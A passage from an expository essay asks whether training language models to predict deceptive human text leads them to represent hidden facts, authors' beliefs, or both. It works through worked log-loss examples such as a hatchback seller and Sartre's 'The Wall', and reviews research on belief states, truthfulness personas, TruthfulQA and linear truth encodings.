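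Their experiment offers some evidence that a model can represent hidden quantities, but it doesn't show that a model can infer what a liar is hiding. They trained a small model on more than two million computer-generated poker hands, in which the simulated players bluffed at different rates. A probe's estimates of one player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the chances computed by simulation. But in that test the text showed the player's own cards and hid everyone else's, so the model had learned something about how strong a visible hand is but may not have been able to infer a bluffer's cards.

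We therefore need further assumptions to conclude that a model represents whatever is useful for prediction. One is that its capacity is limited. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each affecting 50 kinds of sentence, in both honest and dishonest text. A model that stored every probability separately would need 100,000 entries. If it stored each fact once, plus a rule for each combination of sentence type and intent, it would need 1,100. Only a model without room for the 100,000 entries has to find something like the shorter list.

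Many texts must also depend on the same fact. In the coin-flip example, knowing the fact without the intent saves 0.28 bits per claim, so a file compressor that used one bit to store the fact would save more than that bit after four claims. Training a neural network doesn't penalize storage in this way, but the comparison shows which facts are worth storing. Thousands of texts depend on what camels keep in their humps, whereas perhaps one advertisement depends on the hatchback's collision. The pressure to store a hidden fact is therefore greatest for public facts, which a model can usually learn from honest texts anyway. A model can at most learn in advance how to infer private facts.

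The remaining assumption is that the model generalizes. Good predictions on new text rule out the crudest shortcuts, such as memorizing advertisements. But *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that an analysis of the ideal predictor doesn't cover how a model will behave on sequences it never saw in training, so the theory doesn't establish that a trained model will generalize.

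Inferring the right variable also doesn't ensure good predictions on new cases. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, compared ordinary transformers with modified ones that had to compress a set of worked examples into a short summary before answering a new question. The tasks ranged from fitting a line to predicting gene activity, and each set of examples shared a hidden variable, such as the slope of the line. The modified transformers did about as well as the ordinary ones on familiar kinds of problem and no better on unfamiliar ones. Their summaries often contained the right variable, but the rest of the network used it badly. When Mittal and colleagues supplied the correct formula for using the variable, performance on unfamiliar problems improved considerably. These models weren't predicting successive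 tokens, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes an extra training task, in which a model's current internal state must be enough to predict its next one. One reason is that next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee a compact representation of whatever produces the text.

### Belief states

Prediction can still lead a network to represent hidden variables. The clearest evidence comes from artificial languages whose workings researchers know exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) aimed to make Sutskever's intuition about prediction and understanding precise. They generated text with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move randomly between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The best predictor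 of such a machine keeps a belief state, which is the probability that the machine is in each hidden state.

After each token, the predictor updates its belief state by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓu)

Here η is the old belief state, a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. Tₓ is a table for the token x that has just appeared. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. Since u is a column of ones, the denominator is the sum of the entries of ηTₓ, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

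One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It is either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The next digit is therefore twice as likely to be the random one as the fixed 0, so the observer gives 0 a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

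A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. Before reading anything, the observer gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 1. After reading 0 and then 1, the observer again gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 1, but now knows that a 0 will follow it. A predictor that treated these two situations as the same would predict the next digit equally well but do worse on the one after it. Keeping information about later tokens can therefore help a network even if it predicts only one token at a time.

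Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on text from machines with three to five hidden states, then used linear regression to recover the correct belief states from the activations. In one test, the machine emitted two random bits followed by a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). They found the belief states only by combining the activations from all the layers.

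Large pretrained models show something similar. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of the hidden Markov models were designed for the study, so the language models had probably not seen them before. At the best layer, linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing one belief state with another in the activations moved the model's predictions towards those that fit the new state, while inserting a random belief state didn't.

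This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses what the probe found. But Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a rule using only the last few letters could have predicted as accurately as the models. They also could not establish whether the part of the belief state that doesn't affect the next token influences later predictions.

### Belief states and facts about the world

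The hidden states in this theory are states of the process that generates the text, which need not correspond to facts about the world. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, and the theory concerns the smallest description that still predicts it. If each seller on the website where half the hatchbacks have crashed repeats the same claim in every sentence, there are four combinations of fact and intent but only two kinds of advertisement. The smallest description therefore has two states, "says crashed" and "says never crashed", and an ideal predictor needs to track only which kind of advertisement it is processing.

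That changes if some of the documents end with an independent inspector's report. A sound car with an honest seller and a crashed car with a lying seller still produce the same claim, but different reports. A predictor that has picked up hints of dishonesty can use them to predict what the inspector will write. So a fact belongs in the ideal belief state when it affects later text in a way the rest of the state doesn't already cover. If only the seller's belief about the car affects the text, the ideal predictor needs to track that belief but not the collision itself.

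Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, give an example of hidden states that aren't things in the world. They trained networks on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, but that have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum physics. The networks' activations matched that description, although the networks were ordinary software. The networks had learned a compact summary of the past for predicting the future.

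Even an ideal predictor doesn't have to store its belief state in a form that linear regression can recover. Shai and colleagues note that a hand-built transformer predicts the bit-comparison sequence perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Researchers found by experiment that trained networks do represent them linearly, but the theory of prediction doesn't guarantee it.

The argument about liars also requires a model to keep the fact separate from what the author writes, but a claim links the fact to the author's intent. Before a seller on the website writes anything, the two are independent. Once the seller writes "never crashed", either the car is sound and the seller is honest (80%), or the car has crashed and the seller is lying (20%). A model that stored only the separate figures, 80% sound and 20% lying, would treat them as independent and give the seller a 68% chance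 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) of repeating the claim. A seller who sticks to the story is certain to repeat it, so the model would incur an avoidable loss of 0.56 bits.

Trained networks still tend to store variables separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the output of five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint representation of all five would need 242 dimensions, while separate representations need only 10 in total. When the processes were independent, the networks ended up using about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242. When the tokens linked the processes, the networks still started with separate representations, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and then gradually added dimensions.

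Leaving part of an interaction out of the text has the opposite effect. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that responded to each other. An ideal predictor could track the agents separately, in 8 dimensions altogether, when the sequence showed both agents' actions, but had to track them jointly, in about 22, when it left out one agent's actions. The trained networks also used more dimensions when part of the interaction was missing (27 on average instead of 16). Deceptive text leaves out much of how it came to be written, so a model might not represent facts and intentions entirely separately. However, nobody has shown that results from these tiny systems apply to lies in ordinary language.

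### How small the gain is

Even where tracking a hidden fact saves bits, it does so on very few tokens. The estimates below assume an average loss of 2.5 bits per token and 10 trillion training tokens. The other inputs are guesses, so the table gives a wide range.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are in deceptive text | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of those tokens that depend on the hidden fact | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
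| Average saving on each such token | 0.02 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Saving averaged over all tokens | 0.0000001 bits | 0.00006 bits | 0.00175 bits |
| Share of the model's total loss | 0.000004% | 0.0024% | 0.07% |
| Saving over the whole training text | 1 million bits | 600 million bits | 17.5 billion bits |

The middle estimate is much too small to notice in a model's overall loss. A model could therefore have an excellent average loss without tracking hidden facts, so a low loss is no evidence that it tracks them. But 600 million bits is 75 megabytes, which is probably far more than it would take to write down some general rules about how liars behave. A skill that applies to millions of deceptive texts could therefore be worth learning even though each text contributes almost nothing. The cautious estimate is only about 125 kilobytes, which makes this argument much weaker. Training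 also adjusts the model a little at a time, rather than comparing the total bits a skill would save with the bits needed to describe it, and improvements that affect more tokens compete for the same capacity.

There is little real data to narrow these guesses. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* uses a collection of news articles in which annotators judged whether each event mentioned had happened. Among the events they were certain about, 2.09% had not happened. This figure gives a rough sense of scale, but it isn't a rate of lying, since an article may mention an event only to report that it never took place.

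Events that didn't happen also cluster within articles. Two mentions from the same article both concern such events about twice as often as chance would predict, so finding one raises the probability for another from about 2% to about 4%. Knowing whether one event happened reduces uncertainty about whether another did by only about 0.0003 bits. In an artificial dataset, a single truthfulness variable can provide up to one bit, roughly 3,000 times as much. A model could gain more information from real articles by combining many mentions with clues such as style and source, but then it might be relying on those clues instead of on whether the statements are true.

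## The objection that the author's beliefs are enough

The calculations so far did not distinguish between whether the hatchback has crashed and whether its seller thinks it has, but she could be mistaken. If she never found the invoice, she will write that the car has never been in an accident, and someone who expects her to admit to the collision will predict her words worse than someone who knows only what she thinks. The objection is that the facts can affect what any author writes only through the author's mind, so a model that represents what authors believe and want gains nothing by also representing the facts.

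### Screening off

Once a predictor knows what the author believes, the facts add no information about what the author will write. In probability terms, the author's belief screens off the world from the text. For example, airport passengers walk to the gate shown on the departure board. Anyone who has read the board can predict where they will go, and learning where the plane really is won't improve the prediction.

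Let W be the fact, M the author's state of mind, X the next token and C the text before it. The objection assumes that

p(X | C, M, W) = p(X | C, M), and therefore I(X; W | C, M) = 0

M has to cover everything in the author's mind that affects the text, including her intent and any effects of the fact that she has noticed, such as the unevenly worn tyres. If M covered only her belief about accidents, W would still help predict a remark about the tyres.

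The assumption also implies that knowing the fact can never save more bits than knowing the author's mind, though it may save nearly as many. Suppose half the cars on a website have crashed, every seller honestly writes "crashed" or "never crashed", and sellers are right about their own cars 95% of the time.

| What the predictor knows | Average loss on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| Whether the car has crashed | 0.29 bits |
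| What the seller believes | 0 bits |
| Both | 0 bits |

The fact alone saves 0.71 bits, because it is good evidence of what the seller believes. A predictor already given her belief gains nothing from the fact, but one given only the fact can still save 0.29 bits by learning what she believes.

*Language Models as Agent Models* contains the clearest model of this situation. In Andreas's account of writing, described earlier, an author's beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces the text. The account leaves out the state of the world. Andreas illustrated it with an invented encyclopaedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. A small neural network trained on 10,000 of their articles learned to tell the types of author apart.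 A linear classifier identified the type from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

The text of this encyclopaedia doesn't depend on whether the A-type or the B-type authors are right, so a model could predict it perfectly without representing which of them is. Andreas concludes that if a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any statement. It encodes only the beliefs of the author whose text it is predicting.

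*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a related effect in larger models. Training Llama models on sentences that express a reaction moved them towards the belief behind it, such as "I am worthless" or "I am capable", even on kinds of questions left out of the training. The models could pick up the belief although such sentences don't show whether the speaker really is worthless.

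However, the objection depends on an assumption built into the invented encyclopaedia, that its authors' beliefs weren't formed by living in a shared world. Real people mostly agree about which country Paris is in because they live in the same world. Most replies to the objection start from that difference.

### A lie that came true

Jean-Paul Sartre's short story "The Wall" is a clear example of a speaker's belief differing from the facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) recounts it, the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War have condemned a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, to death, and they ask him where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta believes Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he tries to mislead the guards by saying that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him and let Ibbieta go.

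Ibbieta told the truth while trying to lie, like the seller whose invoice was for a different car. By the definition most widely accepted among philosophers, he did lie, but he didn't deceive the guards about where Gris was.

Suppose Gris could be in any of five places, and three observers try to predict which one Ibbieta will name. The first observer knows nothing, gives each place 20%, and loses 2.3 bits when Ibbieta says "the cemetery". The second knows that Ibbieta wants to mislead and believes Gris is at the cousins' house. This observer rules out the house, gives the other four places 25% each, and loses 2 bits. The third knows that Gris is in the cemetery and assumes that Ibbieta knows too. A liar would avoid the true answer, so this observer gives the cemetery 1% and loses 6.6 bits. Knowing the truth made the third observer's prediction much worse than the first's, because the third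 observer took the truth for Ibbieta's belief.

A transcript of the interrogation would depend on where Gris was only if it continued past Ibbieta's answer, whereas the garrison's record of that day's arrests would depend on it directly. Representing both Gris's real location and Ibbieta's mistaken belief about it would help a model predict the two documents, but only because the arrest record has a different author, who found out where Gris was.

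### Deceivers usually know what they are hiding

Although "The Wall" shows that a liar only has to *think* they know the truth, cases like Ibbieta's are rare. TheCollector's *The Ending of Sartre's Story "The Room" Explained* states the ordinary view that a liar must first know the truth, and its example is a dieter who eats a sugary snack and then denies it. People seldom misremember what they ate an hour ago, or imagine an invoice for a car repair. So if a model represents what a typical liar believes, it also represents a fact.

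That is true, and it matters in practice, because someone who could read the seller's belief about the collision from a model's activations would learn about the collision. But it doesn't make training favor either representation over the other. Where belief and fact always agree, a model that tracks either has the same log loss, and we can't tell from the text which one it tracks. The losses differ only when a liar is mistaken about the facts, and then the model that tracks belief predicts better.

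How often liars are wrong depends on what they lie about. They are most often right about their own affairs, which a model can't have learned about from other texts. On public questions they share the errors of their time. Suppose an eighteenth-century quack knowingly sells chalk pills as mercury to people with syphilis. Like most doctors of his day, he believes that real mercury would cure them. To predict his advertisement, a model needs both his true belief that the pills are chalk, which he hides, and his false belief that mercury works, which he sincerely holds. For the prediction, the two are the same kind of thing, since both are the quack's beliefs.

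Chat models seem to rely on people's beliefs usually matching the facts. In the DeFaBel experiments, described earlier, the researchers asked chat models to explain their verdicts on whether authors were sincere. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* reports that the models often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. That rule is sensible when nearly everyone knows the answer, because a person who writes something false is then probably lying. It fails for the DeFaBel texts, because many of those who wrote that camels store water in their humps believed it. A model's explanation of its own verdict is weak evidence about how it reached the verdict, but the mistake is what one would expect from a system that doesn't distinguish belief from fact.

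### Many authors, one world

A better reply is that, although the truth adds nothing to predicting a text once the author's belief is known, a model still has to store many authors' beliefs. Suppose 1,000 authors each have an opinion on the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Stored separately, the opinions take 10 million bits. But if each author is right 95% of the time, their opinions have a common cause in the facts. A model could store the 10,000 facts once and then record where each author departs from them. With a 5% error rate, recording the departures takes 0.29 bits per opinion, so the total is about 2.9 million bits. On this view, a model with limited capacity would represent the facts because they are the shortest way to summarise what people believe.

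The same can be true of one person's beliefs. The woman with the hatchback may have noticed the uneven tyres, the odd-coloured door and the new bonnet without connecting them. If a model knew her beliefs about all three, knowing about the collision wouldn't help it predict what she writes. But if it has to guess those beliefs, the simplest way could be to infer the collision.

A table of what most authors believe saves just as much as a table of true answers. If the authors' errors are independent, the majority of 1,000 authors will be right on every question, and the two tables will be identical. The consensus table is better if people share misconceptions, for example if 95% of the authors are wrong on 300 of the questions and the model uses a single rate of departure throughout.

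| What the model stores | Errors are independent | Most authors are wrong about 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every opinion separately | 10 million bits | 10 million bits |
| The facts, plus each author's departures from them | 2.9 million bits | 3.9 million bits |
| The consensus, plus each author's departures from it | 2.9 million bits | 2.9 million bits |

A model could keep the table of facts and add a list of the 300 popular mistakes, which would take only about 2,000 extra bits. Those bits would not improve its predictions of what these authors think, so they are worth storing only if the facts help predict other training text, such as measurements or the writings of a minority who know better.

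Whether a predictor needs to represent the truth therefore depends on what it is scored on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) defend the possibility that language models track truth by comparing them to an investor. She may want only profit, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to get it, and a model trained only to predict tokens might likewise need accurate beliefs about the world. The comparison is fair within limits, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat the question as empirical. But an investor who holds shares for their dividends makes money from how companies perform, whereas a model is scored on how well it predicts what people write about them. The model's task is closer to the newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.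 If the contest were about companies, knowing which ones are sound would help a player only to the extent that the other players knew it too.

Experiments support both the reply and the answer to it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a fictional world of people, countries and occupations, and gave each simulated author its own copy of the facts, with random errors. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs generated from these copies. When each of 100 simulated authors had only 20% of the facts right, the model still completed more than 80% of test sentences correctly if it gave its single most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was right only about as often as the simulated authors.

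The gap between those two figures reflects the training objective, since log loss is lowest when a model reproduces the whole spread of answers, 80% of them wrong. The correct answer is the most common one only because the wrong answers are scattered. *Transcendence* (2024), an earlier study that used chess games, describes the effect as an implicit majority vote, which removes errors as long as they are diverse. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote isn't always reliable. A model can still outdo every individual author if people write more often about what they know well. Then the text on each subject comes disproportionately from people who are right about it, and the consensus in the text can be more accurate than the consensus in the population.

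A defender of the argument can add that truths fit together in a way that errors don't, so a table of facts might take less space to store than a table of popular mistakes. Krestnikov tested something close to this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. At 86 million parameters, the models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability when the errors were random, against 50% for a model that only copied the frequencies. They showed no such preference when the errors came from the main false rules, each applied consistently to every problem of its type. The preference also didn't grow when Krestnikov made a false rule longer to describe, though it should have if storage space were the cause. A misconception that everyone applies in the same way is much like one of those consistent rules.

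Andreas reviews a case from ordinary text, the TruthfulQA test, which consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, the larger of the early models tested were wrong *more* often than the smaller ones, as one would expect if better prediction means better knowledge of what people say. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. So the model had stored more than the most popular answer, but what a careful professor would say is still a belief, though a better-informed one.

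### What readers can check

The seller can't safely deny a collision that buyers can find in a public register of insurance claims. Because the register exists outside her mind, the world seems able to shape her text other than through her beliefs.

Only the seller's guess about the register affects what she writes. She will deny the collision boldly if she thinks that no register exists, and write cautiously if she thinks that buyers can look up every repair, whether or not she is right. Knowing what is really in the register helps a predictor only as evidence of what she expects buyers to find.

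The register can also influence the text after the seller has written it, independently of what she believes. Suppose that sellers who believe their cars are sound write "never crashed" half the time and otherwise don't mention accidents. The website checks the register and deletes 80% of the listings that claim "never crashed" for a car with a collision on record. The claim then appears in 50% of the remaining listings for sound cars, but only 17% of those for crashed cars. All of these sellers have the same belief, yet the car's history now helps to predict the text. Training collections consist of text that editors, moderators and libel lawyers have let through, so screening off probably fails in this way quite often, though nobody seems to have measured how much difference it makes.

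Someone who holds this objection can account for this case by counting the moderators' knowledge and the register's contents as part of the state of mind behind the text. But then "the author's beliefs" means everything that anyone involved knew or had on record, including files that no one has read, which is much closer to the facts than what one seller thinks. A lot of text, such as weather station logs, has no author with beliefs at all. A model has to track the weather to predict those logs, but it doesn't learn to do so from deceptive text.

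### Predicting an error without making it

Yudkowsky's point, described earlier, that a predictor of human errors need not share them suggests another reply. A model may need to start from the right answer to predict which mistake a person will make. For example, someone guessing how the mistaken seller will explain the odd-coloured door might start with the collision, work out what the garage did to the door, and then conclude that an owner who had never seen the invoice would probably blame the sun.

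In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone might multiply two primes, then write the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factorise the product, which is far harder than multiplying. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point against the idea that a model can't become more capable than the people whose writing it was trained on. If that is right, the prediction task doesn't prevent a model from representing more about the car than its seller knows.

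Readers of Yudkowsky's essay mostly accepted this but doubted that it reveals how a model works. One commenter argued that both people and models have limited resources and must use them sparingly. On this view, some errors are systematic, and the simplest way to predict them is often to run the same faulty process. A pupil who forgets to carry will add 47 and 38 and get 75. A model can predict that by adding without carrying, and never needs to compute the correct answer, 85. Other errors are random, and modelling a person in enough detail to foresee them would waste resources. By the same reasoning, a model could learn that owners blame the sun for odd-coloured doors without working out what really happened to this door.

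Another commenter compared the training task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in code. Playing perfectly would require breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games by chance without learning anything about it. Similarly, a flawless predictor of deceptive text might need to know a great deal about the world, but real models are far from flawless, and the earlier estimates suggest that hidden facts contribute very little to their scores.

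Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how models do their most useful thinking. A model might predict the outcome of a news story directly from what it knows, or it might predict how a person would reason about the story, step by step, and reach the outcome that way. In the second case, its ability is a result of predicting people rather than a means of doing so. Christiano thought each method worked better in some respects, and that only experiments could settle the balance between them. In the hatchback example, the first method would give a model a representation of the collision, while the second would give it something more like a mechanic's opinion that there had been one, which would be only as reliable as mechanics' judgments are.

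Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that a model could represent facts that the people who wrote its training text get wrong, but not that training on their errors makes it do so. A reader added in 2024 that the question about models trained only on human text was losing practical importance, since companies now use many other kinds of training. Some of that training can reward correct answers directly, so a current model may represent truth for reasons unrelated to predicting liars.

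### What lies can and cannot teach

When an author lies, their words don't match their beliefs, and when they make an honest mistake, their beliefs don't match the facts.

| Author | Do the words match the belief? | Does the belief match the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller who found the invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Lying seller who found the invoice | No | Yes |
| Honest seller who never found it | Yes | No |
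| Ibbieta | No | No |

Training on deceptive text, such as false advertising, favors models that represent what authors believe separately from what they state. A liar's real belief can influence later parts of the text, and a model that treated every statement as sincere would predict those parts badly. But lies by well-informed people don't favor representing their beliefs separately from the truth, because the two never differ in those texts.

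Lies can make that second distinction harder to learn. In the example of sellers who are right 95% of the time, knowing what an honest seller believes reduces the predictor's loss by 0.29 bits more than knowing whether the car has crashed. If sellers instead write the opposite of what they believe 20% of the time, and the predictor can't tell when, the loss is 0.72 bits if it knows the belief and 0.78 if it knows the fact. The advantage of knowing the belief shrinks to 0.06 bits because the lies make the sellers' honest mistakes harder to detect. It returns to 0.29 bits only if the predictor also knows when a seller is lying.

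To learn the difference between belief and truth, a model needs some texts in which people are mistaken and others that depend on the facts. Suppose the seller who never found the invoice describes her car on a forum as accident-free, and a month later the buyer posts that a garage has found a straightened frame. The model can use her belief to predict her post, but the collision helps it predict the buyer's. Scientific retractions and plane crash reports can provide similar evidence about public matters. Fact-checks also help, but most don't address what the author believed. American fact-checkers often avoid the word "lie" because they can show that a politician's statement is false but seldom that the politician knew it.

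The conclusion of the original argument should therefore be that representing what a liar believes and is hiding helps a model predict the liar well. Experiments such as those in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) are needed to test whether trained models also represent a speaker's belief separately from reality.

### Authors who believe what they write

Much false text is written by people who believe it. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, give the example of someone who sincerely argues that the earth is flat. To predict this person's pamphlets, a model has to represent the flat-earth account of horizons, eclipses and the motives of space agencies. Also representing the earth's real shape would not improve its predictions. The same applies to a sincere propagandist. If he tells his readers that the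 enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, he isn't lying even if there are none, and his writing need not contain any sign that they don't exist.

Authors who believe their own propaganda are hard to recognise, because they can behave much like cynical ones. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (2024) lists shielding an audience from opposing facts among the signs that journalists use to tell propaganda from persuasion, and adds that propagandists often conceal their real aims. But a believer may also shield readers from opposing facts, because he thinks they are enemy lies. The same writer can also believe some of his claims and lie about others. A propagandist who sincerely thinks that his country is winning a just war may know that yesterday's battle cost 4,000 lives and report 400. The objection fully holds for the justice of the war and the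 likely victor, where he conceals no belief of his own. He is lying about the casualties, however, and a model could in principle infer what he knows about them.

People who deceive themselves are harder to classify. TheCollector notes that lying to oneself is surprisingly hard to define, since a liar has to know the truth and tell the falsehood to someone else. The self-deceiver may have once known the truth and lost it. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when they act against their attitudes and often change the attitudes to fit. The effect is stronger when they think they chose freely. A columnist who starts out defending a policy she privately thinks is a failure may, after three years of columns, think it a success. Her later columns no longer hide what she believes,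 as the early ones did, though the wording may hardly have changed.

The self-deceiver may instead half know the truth. A seller might leave the garage's envelope unopened in the glovebox because she suspects what is in it. Her suspicion could show in her advertisement, perhaps as a reluctance to discuss the car's early years. But a suspicion is also a state of mind, so it screens off the collision just as a firm belief would, and in both cases a predictor needs only a model of the author.

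Sometimes a model hardly needs to represent even the author's beliefs. In the DeFaBel texts described earlier, none of the usual cues was significantly related to sincerity, so a model predicting texts like these mainly needs to represent which side the author is arguing for.

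## What models learn when trained on mixtures of true and false text

A language model's training text has no labels marking it as true or false. If the woman with the hatchback writes that it has never crashed, the model receives her sentence in the same form as an honest owner's. It can still learn that some passages are unreliable if unreliable authors have something in common, such as a style, or if the passages contradict facts the model has already stored. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training small models on text whose accuracy they control. Many of these experiments use random errors, but people who set out to mislead often repeat the same falsehood, and governments can make thousands of writers repeat it.

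### Truthful authors as a group

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful authors resemble one another in ways a model can detect. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree about many things. "Truthful" here means consistent with what most experts in a field accept. No author is right about everything, so a model can form a general notion of truthfulness only by linking authors who are right about different subjects. Such a group is called a persona.

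They tested the idea on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions mentioned earlier. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high probability in the training text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The test was especially hard for GPT-3 because they dropped questions that its largest version consistently got right. But larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

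Larger models tended to do worse on TruthfulQA only among small, early models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares successive sizes within 14 families of models, including Llama, Qwen2.5 and OLMo. Among the smaller models within a family, better reasoning scores went with worse TruthfulQA scores. Above a certain size, which differed between families, the two scores rose together. But in families with carefully selected training data, such as Phi, they rose together at every size tested. A better predictor therefore doesn't have to repeat popular errors. One possible reason is that a quiz-style question about a superstition is often followed by a correction, and larger models may be better at learning this pattern. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

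Joshi and colleagues gave the questions to Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, and recorded its activations before it began to answer. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which was better than guessing. Since there was no answer yet, the probe probably detected something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it. This is evidence that the model represents whether a passage is truthful, but not that it represents which answer is true.

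They then trained Alpaca to give truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. An automated judge rated 74% of its new answers truthful, up from 39%, and human ratings rose similarly, from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated judge's figure to 10%. The training and test questions had no facts in common, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the training seems to have changed which answers the model chose rather than taught it new facts. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

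Joshi and colleagues tested more directly what the training text has to contain, using an artificial arithmetic. They invented operators with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and randomly picked one meaning of each as the true one. Each equation in the training text began with the name of the agent that wrote it. In one version, two agents nearly always used the true meaning of every operator and two nearly always used the false one. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general. In the version with a truthful group, a probe could predict more reliably whether the model's answer would be truthful, even for operators the probe hadn't seen.

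They also looked for the answers themselves in the activations of a model trained with such a group. Just before the model answered as the least truthful agent, one probe recovered the correct answer 93% of the time and another recovered the false answer 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right 48% and 25% of the time. The model therefore computed the correct answer while predicting an agent that would give a different one, much as the argument about liars requires.

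However, a probe could also recover the false answer 79% of the time when the model was predicting the most truthful agent. Nothing in the equations showed which meaning was true except which agents used it, and no agent was hiding anything. The experiment shows that a model can represent two groups' answers at once, which fits Andreas's view that models represent authors' beliefs, but it gives no evidence that the model treats either answer as the truth.

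### A single bit for truthfulness

A model can easily sort authors by style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues removed differences in style, so a model could recognise an unreliable passage only by comparing it with facts it had stored. Each training text has four tokens: a subject and an attribute, then another subject and attribute, as in "Capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes. The hidden bit mentioned earlier records whether the attributes were drawn at random.

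The bit helps a model to predict the last token. Suppose a model has memorized every fact. If it ignores the bit, it gives the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest over the whole list. If it uses the bit, it is certain of the correct attribute in a true text and gives every attribute the same probability in a false one. For a long list of N attributes, the average losses on the last token are

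loss ignoring the bit ≈ H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ N

loss using the bit = (1 − ρ) log₂ N

The difference is the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

It is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The main experiments used a list of 512 attributes, for which the exact formulas give these values:

| Share of texts that are true | Loss ignoring the bit | Loss using the bit | Saving |
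|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.49 bits | 4.50 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits | 0.90 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.17 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.020 bits | 0.009 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The model has to infer the bit by comparing the first attribute with the one it has stored for that subject, so only a model that already knows the facts can make the saving. This supports the argument about liars, because knowing that Paris is the capital of France helps a model recognise an unreliable author and so predict what that author writes about Churchill.

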